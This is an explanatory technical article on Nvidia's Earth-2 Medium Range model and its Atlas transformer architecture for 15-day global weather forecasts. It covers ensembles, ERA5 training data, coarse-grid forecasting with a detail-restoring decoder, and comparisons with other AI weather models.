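# Earth-2 Medium Range and Nvidia's Atlas architecture for 15-day weather forecasts

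## What Earth-2 Medium Range forecasts, and the background needed to follow it

Earth-2 Medium Range is an AI model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, released it on 26 January 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society in Houston. From the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, the model calculates the same quantities six hours later, then six hours after that, and so on. It can produce many different forecasts from the same starting point, and forecasters use the spread among them to judge how far to trust them. Earth-2 is Nvidia's name for its family of weather and climate software. This model's design is called Atlas, the name used in most technical writing.

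On the same day, Nvidia also announced Earth-2 Nowcasting, which predicts local storms up to six hours ahead, and Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation (HealDA), which turns raw observations into a forecast's starting state. Medium Range was free to download immediately. Nvidia (2026) presented it as better than leading open models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, on the variables that the industry most often measures. Nvidia seems to have made a broader claim at the press briefing, where, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Open Road In AI Weather Forecasting*, it said that the model beats GenCast across its more than 70 variables. The research paper on Atlas supports the narrower claim better. Atlas's most accurate version leads GenCast for about a week, after which Nvidia's test detects no difference between the two.

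### Forecasting with physics

A weather forecast needs an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and a way to calculate what it will do next. Weather services have long used numerical weather prediction for the calculation. Computers approximate solutions to the equations of fluid motion and heat on a grid, because nobody can solve them exactly for the real atmosphere. The mathematics magazine Plus compares the grid to a television screen, where each box has a single value for pressure, moisture, temperature and so on, just as each pixel has a single colour. The computer applies simplified equations to every box to get the values a short time later, perhaps an hour, and then repeats the process from those values.

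The model can't directly represent anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, so it approximates the effects with a rule of thumb. Smaller boxes help but require much more computation, which is why national weather services own supercomputers. Halving the width of a box gives four times as many columns of air to calculate, and the time steps usually have to be shorter too, so the work increases roughly eightfold.

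Estimating the present state of the atmosphere is difficult because instruments sample it unevenly and miss large parts of it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison for others, fills the gaps with a short-range forecast for the current moment. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the centre combines this forecast with the latest readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources. The readings bring the forecast closer to reality where they are available and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Meteorologists call the result an analysis and the process data assimilation. Data assimilation takes roughly half of the supercomputing in traditional forecasting, according to an estimate that Mike Pritchard, Nvidia's director of climate simulation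 research, gave to The Next Platform and other journalists.

Atlas replaces only the calculation. It still needs somebody's analysis to start from.

### Why forecasts fade, and why forecasters run many of them

Forecasts lose skill as their lead time (how far ahead they look) increases. ECMWF attributes this to the analysis, which is never exactly right, and to the model, which only approximates the atmosphere. Errors from both sources grow as the forecast proceeds, and they are linked because the analysis uses a short forecast from the same model.

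They grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in the starting state can become a large difference in the outcome. The Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?* concludes that there will always be a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict a given detail, because nobody can observe every detail of the starting state. Edward Lorenz, the mathematician and meteorologist who pioneered chaos theory, proposed such a limit in the 1960s. A 2019 study publicised by Penn State put it at around two weeks, even for a near-perfect model with near-perfect starting data. That figure is open to some dispute, because researchers have since used machine learning to optimise starting conditions after the fact and made skilful retrospective forecasts out to at least 33 days. Nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in real time. In practice, 15 days is about the limit of what forecasters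 think possible, and the last few days of a forecast that long will probably be unreliable whoever makes it.

Forecasters deal with this by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts, called members, that start from the same time but differ slightly at random. ECMWF has made ensemble forecasts since 1992. According to its *Fact sheet*, the ensemble now consists of one control forecast, made from the best available data, and 50 others with small changes to the starting state and the model. This physics-based ensemble is called IFS ENS, after ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System, and is one of the two systems Nvidia compared with Atlas in its tests.

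Forecasters can use an ensemble to estimate probabilities. If 35 of 50 members predict temperatures above 30 degrees in a town next Tuesday, the forecaster can put the chance at 70%. ECMWF calls such a forecast reliable if the temperature passes 30 degrees on 70% of the occasions when the forecast gives a 70% chance. A forecaster who quoted the long-term average probability every day would be reliable but of little use to a farmer deciding whether to protect a crop. A good ensemble must also be sharp, meaning that its members stay as close together as the real uncertainty allows. Most of the scores researchers use to compare Atlas and other ensembles check both properties at once.

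The drawback is that 51 forecasts take far more computing than one. AI models can produce a member without solving the equations, which is a large part of their appeal.

### ERA5, the record that AI models learn from

An AI weather model learns to forecast from past examples instead of using equations of motion. *Introduction to AI Weather Models* (Keil and Arnold, 2026), a set of course slides, describes the task as translating one image into another: the state of the atmosphere goes in, and the state a few hours later comes out. To learn this translation, the network needs a long and complete record of past atmospheric states.

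Raw observations have gaps, and the instruments changed over the decades. ECMWF therefore reprocessed the historical observations with a single data-assimilation system, a process called reanalysis. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) describes the product as "maps without gaps". The fifth generation, ERA5, gives hourly estimates from January 1940 to the present on a grid of about 31 km, with 137 levels from the ground up to 80 km, according to ECMWF's specification. Developers have trained most of today's AI weather models on it. Its successor, ERA6, is due in 2027.

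Nvidia trained Atlas on ERA5 states taken every six hours from 1980 to 2019 and kept 2020 for testing. This gives about 58,000 training snapshots. Each snapshot contains an enormous amount of data, but the number of snapshots is modest, and developers can't collect more past weather data of the same quality.

ERA5 also comes partly from a physics model, which filled in values where observations were missing. A network trained on ERA5 learns ECMWF's reconstruction of the atmosphere, including its errors, and reproducing those errors improves its score when it is tested against ERA5. The AI models therefore still depend on numerical weather prediction, because they learned from several decades of its output. ERA5 also can't be used to start a live forecast because, according to Keil and Arnold, it runs five days behind.

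### From single forecasts to ensembles

AI models became serious competitors to physics-based forecasting in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia's FourCastNet appeared in February 2022, and Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei Cloud, and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed within the year. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) credits Pangu-Weather with being the first AI model more accurate than traditional numerical prediction. Pangu-Weather has four networks, which forecast one, three, six and 24 hours ahead. It can reach 31 hours in three steps, of 24, six and one hours, instead of 31 one-hour steps, which gives errors fewer chances to build up.

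These models gave a single forecast, and their training tended to blur it. Suppose a storm in five days' time is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, a half-strength storm on both tracks, even though no such storm will occur. Because such forecasts still have a low average error, headline scores overstated how well the early models predicted the events that matter most to the public.

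The remedy was to train networks to produce many different and individually plausible forecasts, as a physics-based ensemble does. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which its developers first described in December 2023, established this approach and outscored ECMWF's ensemble. ECMWF was also building its own AI models. It put a single-forecast system into daily operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July 2025, according to its *Modelling and Prediction*. AI ensembles that beat physics-based ones already existed when Atlas arrived, so Atlas needed some other advantage to stand out.

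### The argument for a plain transformer

That something is simplicity. Nvidia's researchers argue in the Atlas paper that AI forecasting has split into three families of elaborate, custom-made designs, and that this variety hides what makes a forecast accurate.

One family of models, which includes the later versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet, uses spherical harmonics, smooth wave patterns defined on a sphere. Graph networks such as GraphCast lay a mesh of points over the Earth and pass information between neighbouring points. Models such as Pangu-Weather adapt vision transformers, which were designed to recognise images, to the Earth's geometry.

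This tailoring was needed because weather data usually come on a latitude-longitude grid, which distorts the sphere, and an ordinary image network has no built-in way to account for the distortion. At 60 degrees north, grid points are half as far apart from east to west as they are at the equator, and every point in the top row is the North Pole.

Nvidia's Atlas architecture adapts a diffusion transformer, a general-purpose network originally designed to generate images. A transformer cuts its input into patches and learns from data how much each patch should influence every other. The researchers report that forecasts kept improving as they enlarged the network during development, and that the same network worked with three different methods of generating an ensemble. They conclude that scaling up a general-purpose model is enough to produce state-of-the-art forecasts.

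Pritchard put it more warmly to The Next Platform: "Philosophically, scientifically, it's a return to simplicity." There is a practical side to this too. Transformers are in use everywhere from drug discovery to self-driving cars, so a weather model that uses one inherits the software and engineering that those industries have paid for. (Nvidia sells the chips that all of them run on, and has its own reasons to welcome the convergence.)

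The thesis needs two qualifications. First, Atlas's design is simple but large. It has a little over four billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* gives a total of about 256 million for Pangu-Weather's four networks. If Atlas does well, that shows a large, simple design is enough, but not whether a specialised design of the same size would do better. Second, not all of Atlas is simple. The researchers found that the standard way of compressing images made their forecasts worse, so they had to devise their own method for shrinking the weather data and restoring the detail.

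### The 75 variables

Atlas works on a grid of 721 rows and 1,440 columns, with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. It predicts 75 numbers at each point.

| Group | Variables | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At 13 pressure levels | Geopotential, temperature, eastward wind, northward wind, specific humidity | 65 |
| At or near the surface | Eastward and northward wind at 10 m and at 100 m, temperature at 2 m, surface pressure, mean sea-level pressure, total water vapour in the column of air | 8 |
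| Ocean | Sea surface temperature | 1 |
| Precipitation | Total precipitation | 1 |

The list in the Atlas paper has only 74 variables, although the text gives the total as 75. The missing one is surface pressure, which appears in the model card, Nvidia's *Earth-2 Checkpoints*.

Meteorologists prefer to measure height by pressure, which falls steadily with altitude. The 13 levels run from 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), close to sea level, to 50 hPa, about 20 km up in the stratosphere. Geopotential is in effect the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. Its value at 500 hPa, or Z500, is around 5.5 km and shows the large atmospheric waves that steer storms, so nearly every comparison of forecasting models includes it. Specific humidity is the fraction of the air's mass that is water vapour. Winds at 100 m are included because that is close to the hub height of a wind turbine. Cloud cover,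 sunshine and snowfall are not among the forecast variables, so anyone who needs them has to derive them by other means.

### One step of a forecast

One state of the atmosphere on this grid consists of about 78 million numbers, so Atlas predicts the next state in stages. It first averages the present state and the one from six hours before down to a one-degree grid, which has a sixteenth as many points. The large transformer then predicts, with some randomness, how this coarse picture will change over the next six hours. A second network, the decoder, uses the coarse change and the detailed present state to work out the matching change on the quarter-degree grid. Adding that change to the present state gives the weather six hours later. Atlas feeds the new state back in and repeats the process, reaching day 15 after 60 rounds. Another run from the same start with new random numbers gives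 another member of the ensemble.

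## Forecasting on a coarser grid and restoring the detail

Image generators usually compress each picture into a much smaller set of numbers, called its latent representation, generate something new in that form, and expand the result to full size. Atlas handles weather in a similar way, because a transformer that compared every part of a quarter-degree globe with every other part would need an impractical amount of computing. The compression is the main custom-made part of Atlas. The Atlas paper, *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026), by Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, compares it with the kind that image generators use.

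### From 78 million numbers to five million

At full resolution, one state of the atmosphere has 721 × 1,440 × 75 = 77,868,000 values. The one-degree grid keeps all 75 variables but spaces points about 111 km apart at the equator, so a state has 181 × 360 × 75 = 4,887,000 values, about 16 times fewer.

Atlas shrinks the data with bilinear interpolation, a common way to resize photographs. Each new value is an average of the nearest old values, up to four, with closer ones weighted more. The method has no learned parameters and handles each variable separately, so the coarse temperature map still shows temperature and a meteorologist could read it.

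A grid can represent a wave only if it has at least two points per wavelength, so the shortest wave that fits on the one-degree grid is about 220 km long at the equator, compared with about 56 km on the original grid. The coarser grid keeps a storm system a thousand kilometres across almost intact, but it loses most of the core of a hurricane or of the narrow belt of wind along a cold front.

### How much of the lost detail was predictable

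Kossaifi and colleagues defend the one-degree grid on physical grounds, arguing that features smaller than about 70 km are deterministically unpredictable over a single six-hour step. This means that no single forecast can reliably put them in the right place, and a network's predictions of them would mostly be guesses.

Kovachki's March 2026 slides, *Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, give the reasoning for forecasting on a coarser grid. Small errors in a chaotic system grow at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, and in the atmosphere, errors in small features grow faster. If λ(k) is the growth rate for features of wavenumber k (a high k means short waves), those features stay predictable for roughly 1/λ(k). This is days for features larger than about 1,000 km and hours for those smaller than about 100 km. Kovachki puts the limit for a six-hour forecast at 50 to 100 km.

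The slides also show that the atmosphere's kinetic energy falls off as k⁻³ at large scales, so waves half as long have an eighth of the energy. At scales of a few hundred kilometres or less, it falls off as k⁻⁵ᐟ³, so waves half as long have about a third. Long waves therefore account for most of the variation in the weather and most of the error in a global average, so dropping the short waves worsens that average only slightly.

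The 70 km figure itself has a narrower basis than its use in the Atlas paper suggests. Kossaifi and colleagues take it from Surcel, Zawadzki and Yau (2015), in *A Study on the Scale Dependence of the Predictability of Precipitation Patterns*, who studied only rain. A follow-up, *More on the Scale Dependence of the Predictability of Precipitation Patterns* (2017), by Surcel, Zawadzki and colleagues, explains the method. To compare two rain maps X and Y at a given scale, they calculate

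R = (Var X + Var Y) / Var(X + Y),

where Var is the variance at that scale. The ratio is ½ if the maps agree perfectly and 1 if they have nothing to do with each other. The largest scale at which R equals 1 is the decorrelation scale. Below it, one map is no help in predicting the other.

In the 2015 study, the decorrelation scale between members of an American storm forecast reached 300 km after 30 hours. The follow-up, which used 169 forecasts from six spring seasons over the United States, found a scale of about 200 km after 18 hours. The forecasts did worse when compared with observed rain, and in the first season's data they lost all skill below 100 km within 12 hours. For rain, a limit of about 70 km at six hours is reasonably consistent with these results.

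But rain from spring thunderstorms is among the patchiest things forecasters predict. Pressure and temperature vary more smoothly, and some of their fine detail stays in place because mountains and coastlines cause it. For most of Atlas's other 74 variables, useful detail at scales below 70 km probably lasts six hours.

Even if the 70 km figure is right for everything, the argument doesn't cover all the detail the grid discards. With points 111 km apart, the grid also loses somewhat larger features that are still partly predictable. Atlas's decoder recovers them using the current weather at full resolution.

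There is good independent evidence that a coarse grid is enough for the broad flow. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026) describes Mosaic, a model with only 214 million parameters that works on a 1.5-degree grid, coarser even than Atlas's compressed one. Mosaic forecast large-scale flow ten days ahead nearly as well as, or better than, two leading models. Its average error on Z500 was 610 m²/s², against 622 for ECMWF's ensemble. Its CRPS, which scores the whole ensemble and is better when lower, was 258, against 254 for GenCast. The test put every model's output on a 1.5-degree grid before scoring, so the other models got no credit for finer detail.

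### Predicting the change instead of the state

Some notation makes the rest easier to follow. Let x₀ be the full-resolution state now, x₁ the state six hours from now and x₋₁ the state six hours ago. Let B stand for the bilinear shrinking. Then

z₀ = B(x₀) is the latent state, the present weather on the one-degree grid, and

r₁ = B(x₁ − x₀) is the latent residual, the coming six-hour change on the same grid.

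B only takes weighted averages, so subtracting before or after shrinking gives the same result, and r₁ equals z₁ − z₀. The large transformer learns the probability distribution of r₁ given z₀ and z₋₁. At every step, the model draws one random sample from this distribution for each ensemble member.

Suppose the temperature at some point is 281.0 kelvin now and will be 282.5 in six hours. A network that predicts the state has to reproduce the 281 it was given, and a half-percent error in that value is about 1.4 degrees, nearly as large as the change itself. A network that predicts the change only has to produce the 1.5. Even if it outputs zero everywhere, the forecast is the current weather, which is a tolerable guess at six hours. Kovachki describes the task as learning a "perturbation of identity", meaning a small change to the input. Nvidia also rescales the changes by their own mean and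 standard deviation, separately from the states, so that a typical change in any variable is about one in size. Kossaifi and colleagues report that predicting changes worked better in their tests.

Zhdanov and colleagues think it is a mistake to compute each new state by adding a predicted change to the old one. Any fine-grained noise in the old state carries over, and the predicted change adds more. Over dozens of steps the noise could build up, a problem they call residual high-frequency leakage. Mosaic therefore predicts the next state directly.

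Zhdanov and colleagues' evidence is fairly thin. They trained a second version of Mosaic that predicts changes and is otherwise identical, then compared each version's energy in the shortest waves with ERA5's. The ratio was 0.97 for the standard version and 1.00 for the change-predicting version, where 1 is a perfect match. They object to the shape of the second version's curve, which dips and then climbs back at the shortest waves, and they attribute the climb to noise. They may well be right, but they made the comparison at a lead time of 24 hours, too early to show a build-up over a long rollout. In Nvidia's case study of one storm, Atlas had slightly too little energy at the finest scales, with no trend over five days. Leakage is a reasonable concern in a model that adds up 60 changes, but so far nobody has shown that it occurs in Atlas.

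### Why Atlas also needs the state from six hours ago

A physics model can forecast from the present state alone. If that state is complete, knowing the past adds nothing to the forecast, a condition mathematicians call the Markov property. The one-degree state is incomplete because many different detailed states reduce to the same coarse one. For example, a sharp front that is strengthening and a broader one that is fading could look alike at one degree but develop quite differently. The coarse state from six hours earlier helps tell them apart by showing how the weather has been changing.

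Kovachki says the model uses a second input because shrinking the data "breaks Markovian structure", and adding history makes up for some of the loss. In Nvidia's tests, the second input made forecasts more stable at longer lead times.

It can't be the whole explanation, because GraphCast and GenCast work at full resolution and also take two past states. The full-resolution state is incomplete, with only 13 of ERA5's 137 levels and nothing about cloud water or soil moisture, so data from the recent past would probably help Atlas even if it forecast at full resolution.

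### How the decoder restores the detail

Written as a formula, the decoder D, which turns the coarse change into a detailed one, satisfies

D(r₁, x₀) ≈ x₁ − x₀,

and the new state is x₀ + D(r₁, x₀).

The decoder relies heavily on its second input, x₀, which is the detailed present state. If the transformer predicts that a stretch of coast will warm by three degrees during the morning, the coarse change alone doesn't show where within that stretch the warming will occur. x₀ and a map of land and sea suggest that the land will warm by more than three degrees and the water hardly at all. Kossaifi and colleagues found that including x₀ improved the reconstruction significantly. They compare the decoder to an ordinary single-forecast weather model that also receives a blurred copy of the right answer.

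Four fields accompany the 75 variables in x₀: the sun's angle at each point, terrain height, a mask separating land from sea, and a mask showing where sea surface temperature is defined. The data then pass through the following stages.

| Stage | Grid | Numbers at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Present state with the four extra fields | 721 × 1,440 | 79 |
| The same after cutting into 4 × 4 patches | 181 × 360 | 1,728 |
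| Coarse change from the transformer | 181 × 360 | 75 |
| The same after widening | 181 × 360 | 768 |
| The two joined together | 181 × 360 | 2,496 |
| Output: the detailed change | 721 × 1,440 | 75 |

The decoder puts the two inputs on the same grid by turning each 4 × 4 patch of the detailed state into a single point that lines up with one point of the coarse change. This needn't lose any information, because the decoder uses 1,728 numbers to describe the 4 × 4 × 79 = 1,264 values in each patch.

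The joined data go through 16 transformer blocks, of the same general kind as in the forecasting network. A final layer expands each point back into a 4 × 4 patch of 75 variables. (The blocks come from an image generator and have an input for the current stage of the generating process, which the decoder has no use for. Nvidia's researchers fixed it at 1, because removing it made the results worse.)

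#### Why a three-by-three window is enough

The forecasting transformer lets every part of the globe influence every other part, while the decoder uses local attention, in which each point exchanges information only with the points in a 3 × 3 window around it. Comparing all 65,160 points with each other would take about 4.2 billion comparisons per block, while the small window takes fewer than 600,000. The rest of each block takes the same amount of computation either way, and Kossaifi and colleagues report that local attention was about ten times faster overall.

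The decoder can work with so little because the coarse change already accounts for long-distance influences. If a high over the Azores affects rain in Norway, that effect is in r₁ before the decoder starts. The decoder then only has to distribute a known regional change among nearby points.

The window also restricts the decoder less than its size suggests. Information can move one grid point further with each block, so after 16 blocks it can travel 16 degrees, or nearly 1,800 km from north to south. A 50-metre-per-second jet stream carries air about 1,100 km in six hours, so over most of the globe the decoder can draw on the whole area from which air could have arrived in that time. The reach from east to west shrinks towards the poles, where the grid points are closer together.

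#### Training and size

Nvidia trained the decoder separately from the forecasting network. The decoder learned to turn true coarse changes from ERA5 into the matching detailed changes. Training minimized the ℓ1 loss, the average absolute difference between the decoder's output and the truth. In a real forecast, the decoder receives predicted coarse changes instead. All three versions of Atlas use the same decoder.

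It has 1.8 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 billion for the forecasting network in the diffusion and stochastic-interpolant versions, so more than two-fifths of the parameters in those models are used to restore detail. Developers of image generators usually use a convolutional network, an older design, for this task, but Kossaifi and colleagues found that a transformer worked significantly better. Its reconstruction errors were typically a tenth of the forecasting network's errors, and they saw no loss of forecast skill in going from the coarse grid back to the fine one.

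### The test against a learned compression

Most image generators compress their data with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. One network compresses the data into a latent representation, and the other reconstructs the data from it. Nvidia's researchers built an autoencoder for weather data and found that it produced worse forecasts than simple averaging, even though an autoencoder can learn which information to keep.

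Their autoencoder turned each state into 64 numbers at each point of a 195 × 390 grid, or 4,867,200 values in total, within half a percent of Atlas's 4,887,000. The researchers tuned the autoencoder until it had the lowest reconstruction error of any learned compression they tried at that size. They then trained forecasting networks on its output using stochastic interpolants, the method behind Atlas's most accurate version.

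At 6 and 12 hours these forecasts were competitive. After that their errors grew faster than Atlas's, and they fell behind even ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A second autoencoder, trained on changes instead of states, reconstructed data more accurately than the first, but its forecasts deteriorated faster, which surprised the researchers. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee a representation that is easy to forecast with.

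The Atlas paper gives two reasons for averaging the atmospheric state instead of compressing it with an autoencoder. First, an autoencoder blends wind, humidity, temperature and geopotential into shared channels, although these variables behave less alike than the three colour channels of a photograph. The blend had a lot of fine-grained variation that was hard to predict. Second, the autoencoder compresses each moment separately, and nothing makes it give similar codes to similar moments. Two states six hours apart could end up far from each other in the latent space, and the forecasting network would then have to learn large, erratic jumps. Averaging avoids both problems, because a small change in the weather always produces a small change in the average.

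The researchers also tried the opposite extreme, bilinear interpolation in both directions with no decoder network. Its reconstruction errors were very high, as expected, because interpolation can't restore lost detail. The trained decoder had the lowest error of all the methods, both in reconstruction and over a full rollout.

This experiment proves less about learned compression than it seems to, because the two systems differ in more than the encoder. Atlas's decoder receives the full-resolution present state, x₀, while the autoencoder's decoder had to rebuild everything from the latent numbers alone. Atlas's decoder is also far larger, with 16 blocks and 2,496 numbers per point, while the autoencoder had eight blocks on each side, starting from 832 numbers and narrowing from there. Kossaifi and colleagues describe no test of a learned encoder paired with a large decoder that also receives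 x₀. The experiment makes a strong case for Atlas's combination of parts but doesn't show how much of the result is due to the averaging.

#### What other developers have found

*LaDCast* (Zhuang and Duraisamy, 2025) uses the approach that Nvidia rejected. It starts from a 1.5-degree grid and compresses each state to 84 × 15 × 30 = 37,800 numbers, about 130 times fewer than Atlas uses. Each point in the latent grid covers a square 12 degrees across. The whole forecast runs in this compressed space, and a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one Nvidia H100 processor.

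In LaDCast, compressing and rebuilding a state, without any forecasting, introduced a typical error of 0.78 degrees in temperature near the ground and 0.65 degrees at 850 hPa. Zhuang and Duraisamy say this reconstruction error limits the model's accuracy, although they still report skill close to that of ECMWF's ensemble. Atlas avoids the error at hour zero because it adds its changes to the original state instead of rebuilding the state. LaDCast's autoencoder also took much longer to train than its forecasting network, at 49 days of H100 time compared with 5.3.

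*OmniCast* (2025), another latent model, likewise describes its autoencoder as setting an upper bound on forecast performance. Even so, *Marchuk* (2026), which forecasts up to 30 days ahead, uses LaDCast's autoencoder unchanged.

The best evidence on the other side comes from simulated fluids. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at compression rates from 48 to 1,280 on simulations of colliding shock waves, convection in a heated layer, and the turbulent gas that forms stars. Reconstruction got steadily worse as compression increased, but their diffusion models' forecasts got worse only in the finest detail, and for convection they sometimes improved. The researchers advise anyone building such a model to try a learned latent space first.

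This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's result if either is a general rule. The most likely explanation is the number of variables. The fluid simulations had four to six variables at each point, closely linked by simple equations, while Atlas has 75 of very different kinds. That would fit Kossaifi and colleagues' account of what went wrong with their autoencoder, but nobody seems to have tested it directly, for instance by compressing each weather variable separately.

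### The decoder adds no randomness of its own

The decoder is deterministic, which is the design's weakest point, at least on paper. It always produces the same detail from the same coarse change and present state. All of Atlas's randomness comes from the forecasting transformer, which works at one-degree resolution.

If all ensemble members start from the same analysis, their fine detail can differ after the first step only to the extent that their coarse changes differ. After that, the decoder builds each member's next detailed state from that member's own previous one, so differences in detail can accumulate, although they must still originate on the coarse grid.

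If features below 70 km really are unpredictable over six hours, as the argument for the coarse grid holds, a faithful ensemble should vary their positions, with a shower over one valley in one member and over the next valley in another. The decoder instead calculates a single answer, and the ℓ1 loss pushes that answer towards the median of the possibilities at each point. If a narrow band of rain has a 30% chance of lying over each of several neighbouring points, the median at each point is zero, and the band can vanish. The early single-forecast models blurred their output for much the same reason, though the blurring affected whole storms rather than details.

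How much this matters depends on how much of the fine detail the coarse change and the present state leave undetermined. The decoder's low reconstruction error suggests they leave little, but that error is a global average. Small features contribute little to it, which is also why the coarse grid was attractive, so a model could get them badly wrong and still score well. In the autoencoder comparison, Kossaifi and colleagues discuss results for temperature, humidity and geopotential, but rain would be a harder test. The slight shortage of fine-scale energy in Atlas's storm forecast is consistent with mild blurring, though it could have other causes.

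Developers who work at finer scales generally add randomness at this stage. Miralles (2026), in *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, starts from a deterministic regional forecast and generates, on a 2.5 km grid, the structure that the forecast leaves unresolved. Nvidia's own *corrdiff-cosmo-era5* (2026), a regional model released in July, takes a similar approach. It pairs a deterministic network for the average outcome with a diffusion transformer whose attention window is 23 points wide, compared with three for Atlas. Atlas's task is easier than that of Miralles's model, since its target grid is about ten times coarser and it only has to update existing detail. A random decoder would also need more compute, because diffusion takes many passes through the network for each step. Nvidia's choice of a deterministic decoder looks sensible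 for a global model, but it makes the spread between ensemble members less trustworthy for a single valley than for a region.

Zhdanov and colleagues raise a different objection to coarse grids, called aliasing. Waves too short for a grid can show up on it as false longer waves, much as a spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly backwards on film. Plain bilinear interpolation is open to this because it uses at most four of the roughly 16 fine values around each coarse point, and Kossaifi and colleagues don't mention any smoothing beforehand. When Zhdanov and colleagues made Mosaic work on a grid half as fine, the energy in its shortest waves rose from 0.97 of the true value to 1.02. This effect is small, and Atlas is probably less exposed to it than most compressed models because its decoder takes the short waves from x₀ rather than reconstructing them from the coarse grid.

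According to NVIDIA's *earth2studio.models.px.Atlas*, the documentation for running the model, a forecast carries forward both a full-resolution state and a separate internal low-resolution one, and users who pass only the full-resolution output back in by hand will get incorrect results. The coarse forecast therefore seems to run largely on its own, while the decoder fills in the detail. In the real atmosphere, small scales also affect large ones, and Surcel and colleagues describe how errors in small features grow and spread to larger ones. Atlas's forecasting transformer receives none of the fine detail directly, so its random draws have to represent those effects.

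## The transformer that predicts the next six hours, and how it was trained

Atlas's forecasting network predicts how the weather on the one-degree grid will change over the next six hours. It is large but otherwise close to a standard diffusion transformer. Nvidia's researchers had to choose how finely to divide the map and whether distant places should influence each other directly, and both choices affect whether a 15-day forecast stays stable.

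### Turning a weather map into tokens

A transformer works on a list of tokens. Each token in Atlas is a small rectangle of the one-degree grid, two points tall and three wide, whereas a language model's tokens are words or parts of words. The 181 × 360 grid yields 91 × 120 = 10,920 tokens, with a little padding because 181 is odd. The network converts each rectangle into 3,328 numbers, 2,496 for the current state and 832 for the history. It then adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that marks the token's place on the map.

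The rectangles span more degrees of longitude than latitude because meridians converge towards the poles. At the equator, each one measures about 222 km from north to south and 334 km from east to west. At 48 degrees of latitude they are square, and closer to the poles they are taller than they are wide. Kossaifi and colleagues note that climate modellers have used similar proportions.

The tokens then pass through 12 blocks, each of which does two things. First, attention moves information between tokens. The network calculates a query q, a key k and a value v for every token, and token i gives token j the weight

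aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √256) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √256).

Token i then receives the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. For a token over Ireland, the model might learn to put a high weight on a deepening low in the Atlantic. Thirteen of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel with 256 numbers each, giving a width of 13 × 256 = 3,328. After attention, a small network processes each token separately. After the last block, a final layer turns each token back into a 2 × 3 patch of 75 variables.

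The width largely determines the number of parameters. A standard diffusion-transformer block of width d has about 18d² parameters: 4d² for attention, 8d² for processing the tokens separately, and 6d² for layers that adjust the block to the current stage of generating a forecast. Twelve blocks of width 3,328 have 2.39 billion, in line with the 2.4 billion in the Atlas paper for Atlas-SI and Atlas-EDM, the stochastic-interpolant and diffusion versions. NVIDIA's model card gives 2.5 billion. Atlas-CRPS, which is trained directly on a forecast score, has 3.3 billion because every block needs extra layers to take in random numbers.

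Twelve blocks is not many for a network this large, and researchers disagree about whether a wide, shallow shape is best for weather. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared wide and narrow versions of existing weather models with similar numbers of parameters, and the wide ones consistently had lower errors. Two of the models did well with a single block, which suggests that predicting the weather six hours ahead is a nearly linear problem. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) used a plain transformer and larger training budgets, and found that width and depth were mostly interchangeable, with some preference for depth.

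### Attention across the whole globe

Letting every token draw on every other is expensive, because doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

| What counts as a token | Tokens | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 patch of the one-degree grid (Atlas) | 10,920 | 119 million |
| Every point of the one-degree grid | 65,160 | 4.2 billion |
| 2 × 3 patch of the quarter-degree grid | 173,280 | 30 billion |
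| Every point of the quarter-degree grid | 1,038,240 | 1.1 trillion |

Making every one-degree point a token would require about 16 times as much computation per block, counting both the comparisons between pairs of tokens and the block's other operations.

Nvidia could also have reached 10,920 tokens on the quarter-degree grid by using patches of 8 × 12 points. Each patch would then contain 7,200 numbers per state, compared with 450 for a patch of the one-degree grid. Because 7,200 is more than twice the width of a token, the network would have had to learn which information to discard.

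Other developers limit which places can exchange information directly. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (Choi and Hong, 2026) describes the usual options: a coarser mesh, larger patches, local windows, or spherical filters that don't depend on the current weather. The paper's model, ASTRA, forecasts on the quarter-degree grid itself. At its one-degree and two-degree levels, it divides the globe into tiles and selects, for each tile, eight others to read from and eight to write to. Full attention at those two levels would have required 4.6 times as much computation for each pass through the network.

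Nvidia's researchers also tried local attention in the forecasting network, since it had worked well in the decoder, but global attention made the forecasts significantly more stable. The researchers suggest that the atmosphere may have long-range correlations that a local window misses. This is plausible, because pressure waves travel at around 300 metres per second, much faster than the air itself, and could cross 6,500 km in six hours.

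The shape of the map may also be part of the reason. The left and right edges of a flat map are far apart, although they meet on the Earth. A network with global attention can learn that they are neighbours, while a simple local window stops at the edge. Kossaifi and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes.

### Why the smallest patches were not the best

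Smaller patches give the network a more detailed view, and in Nvidia's tests they consistently improved the forecast for the next six hours. They also require more memory and computation. At very small sizes, the network began to overfit, meaning it learned accidental features of its training examples that don't apply to new weather. Its forecasts then became unstable when it used its own output as input. The researchers chose 2 × 3 patches as the best compromise.

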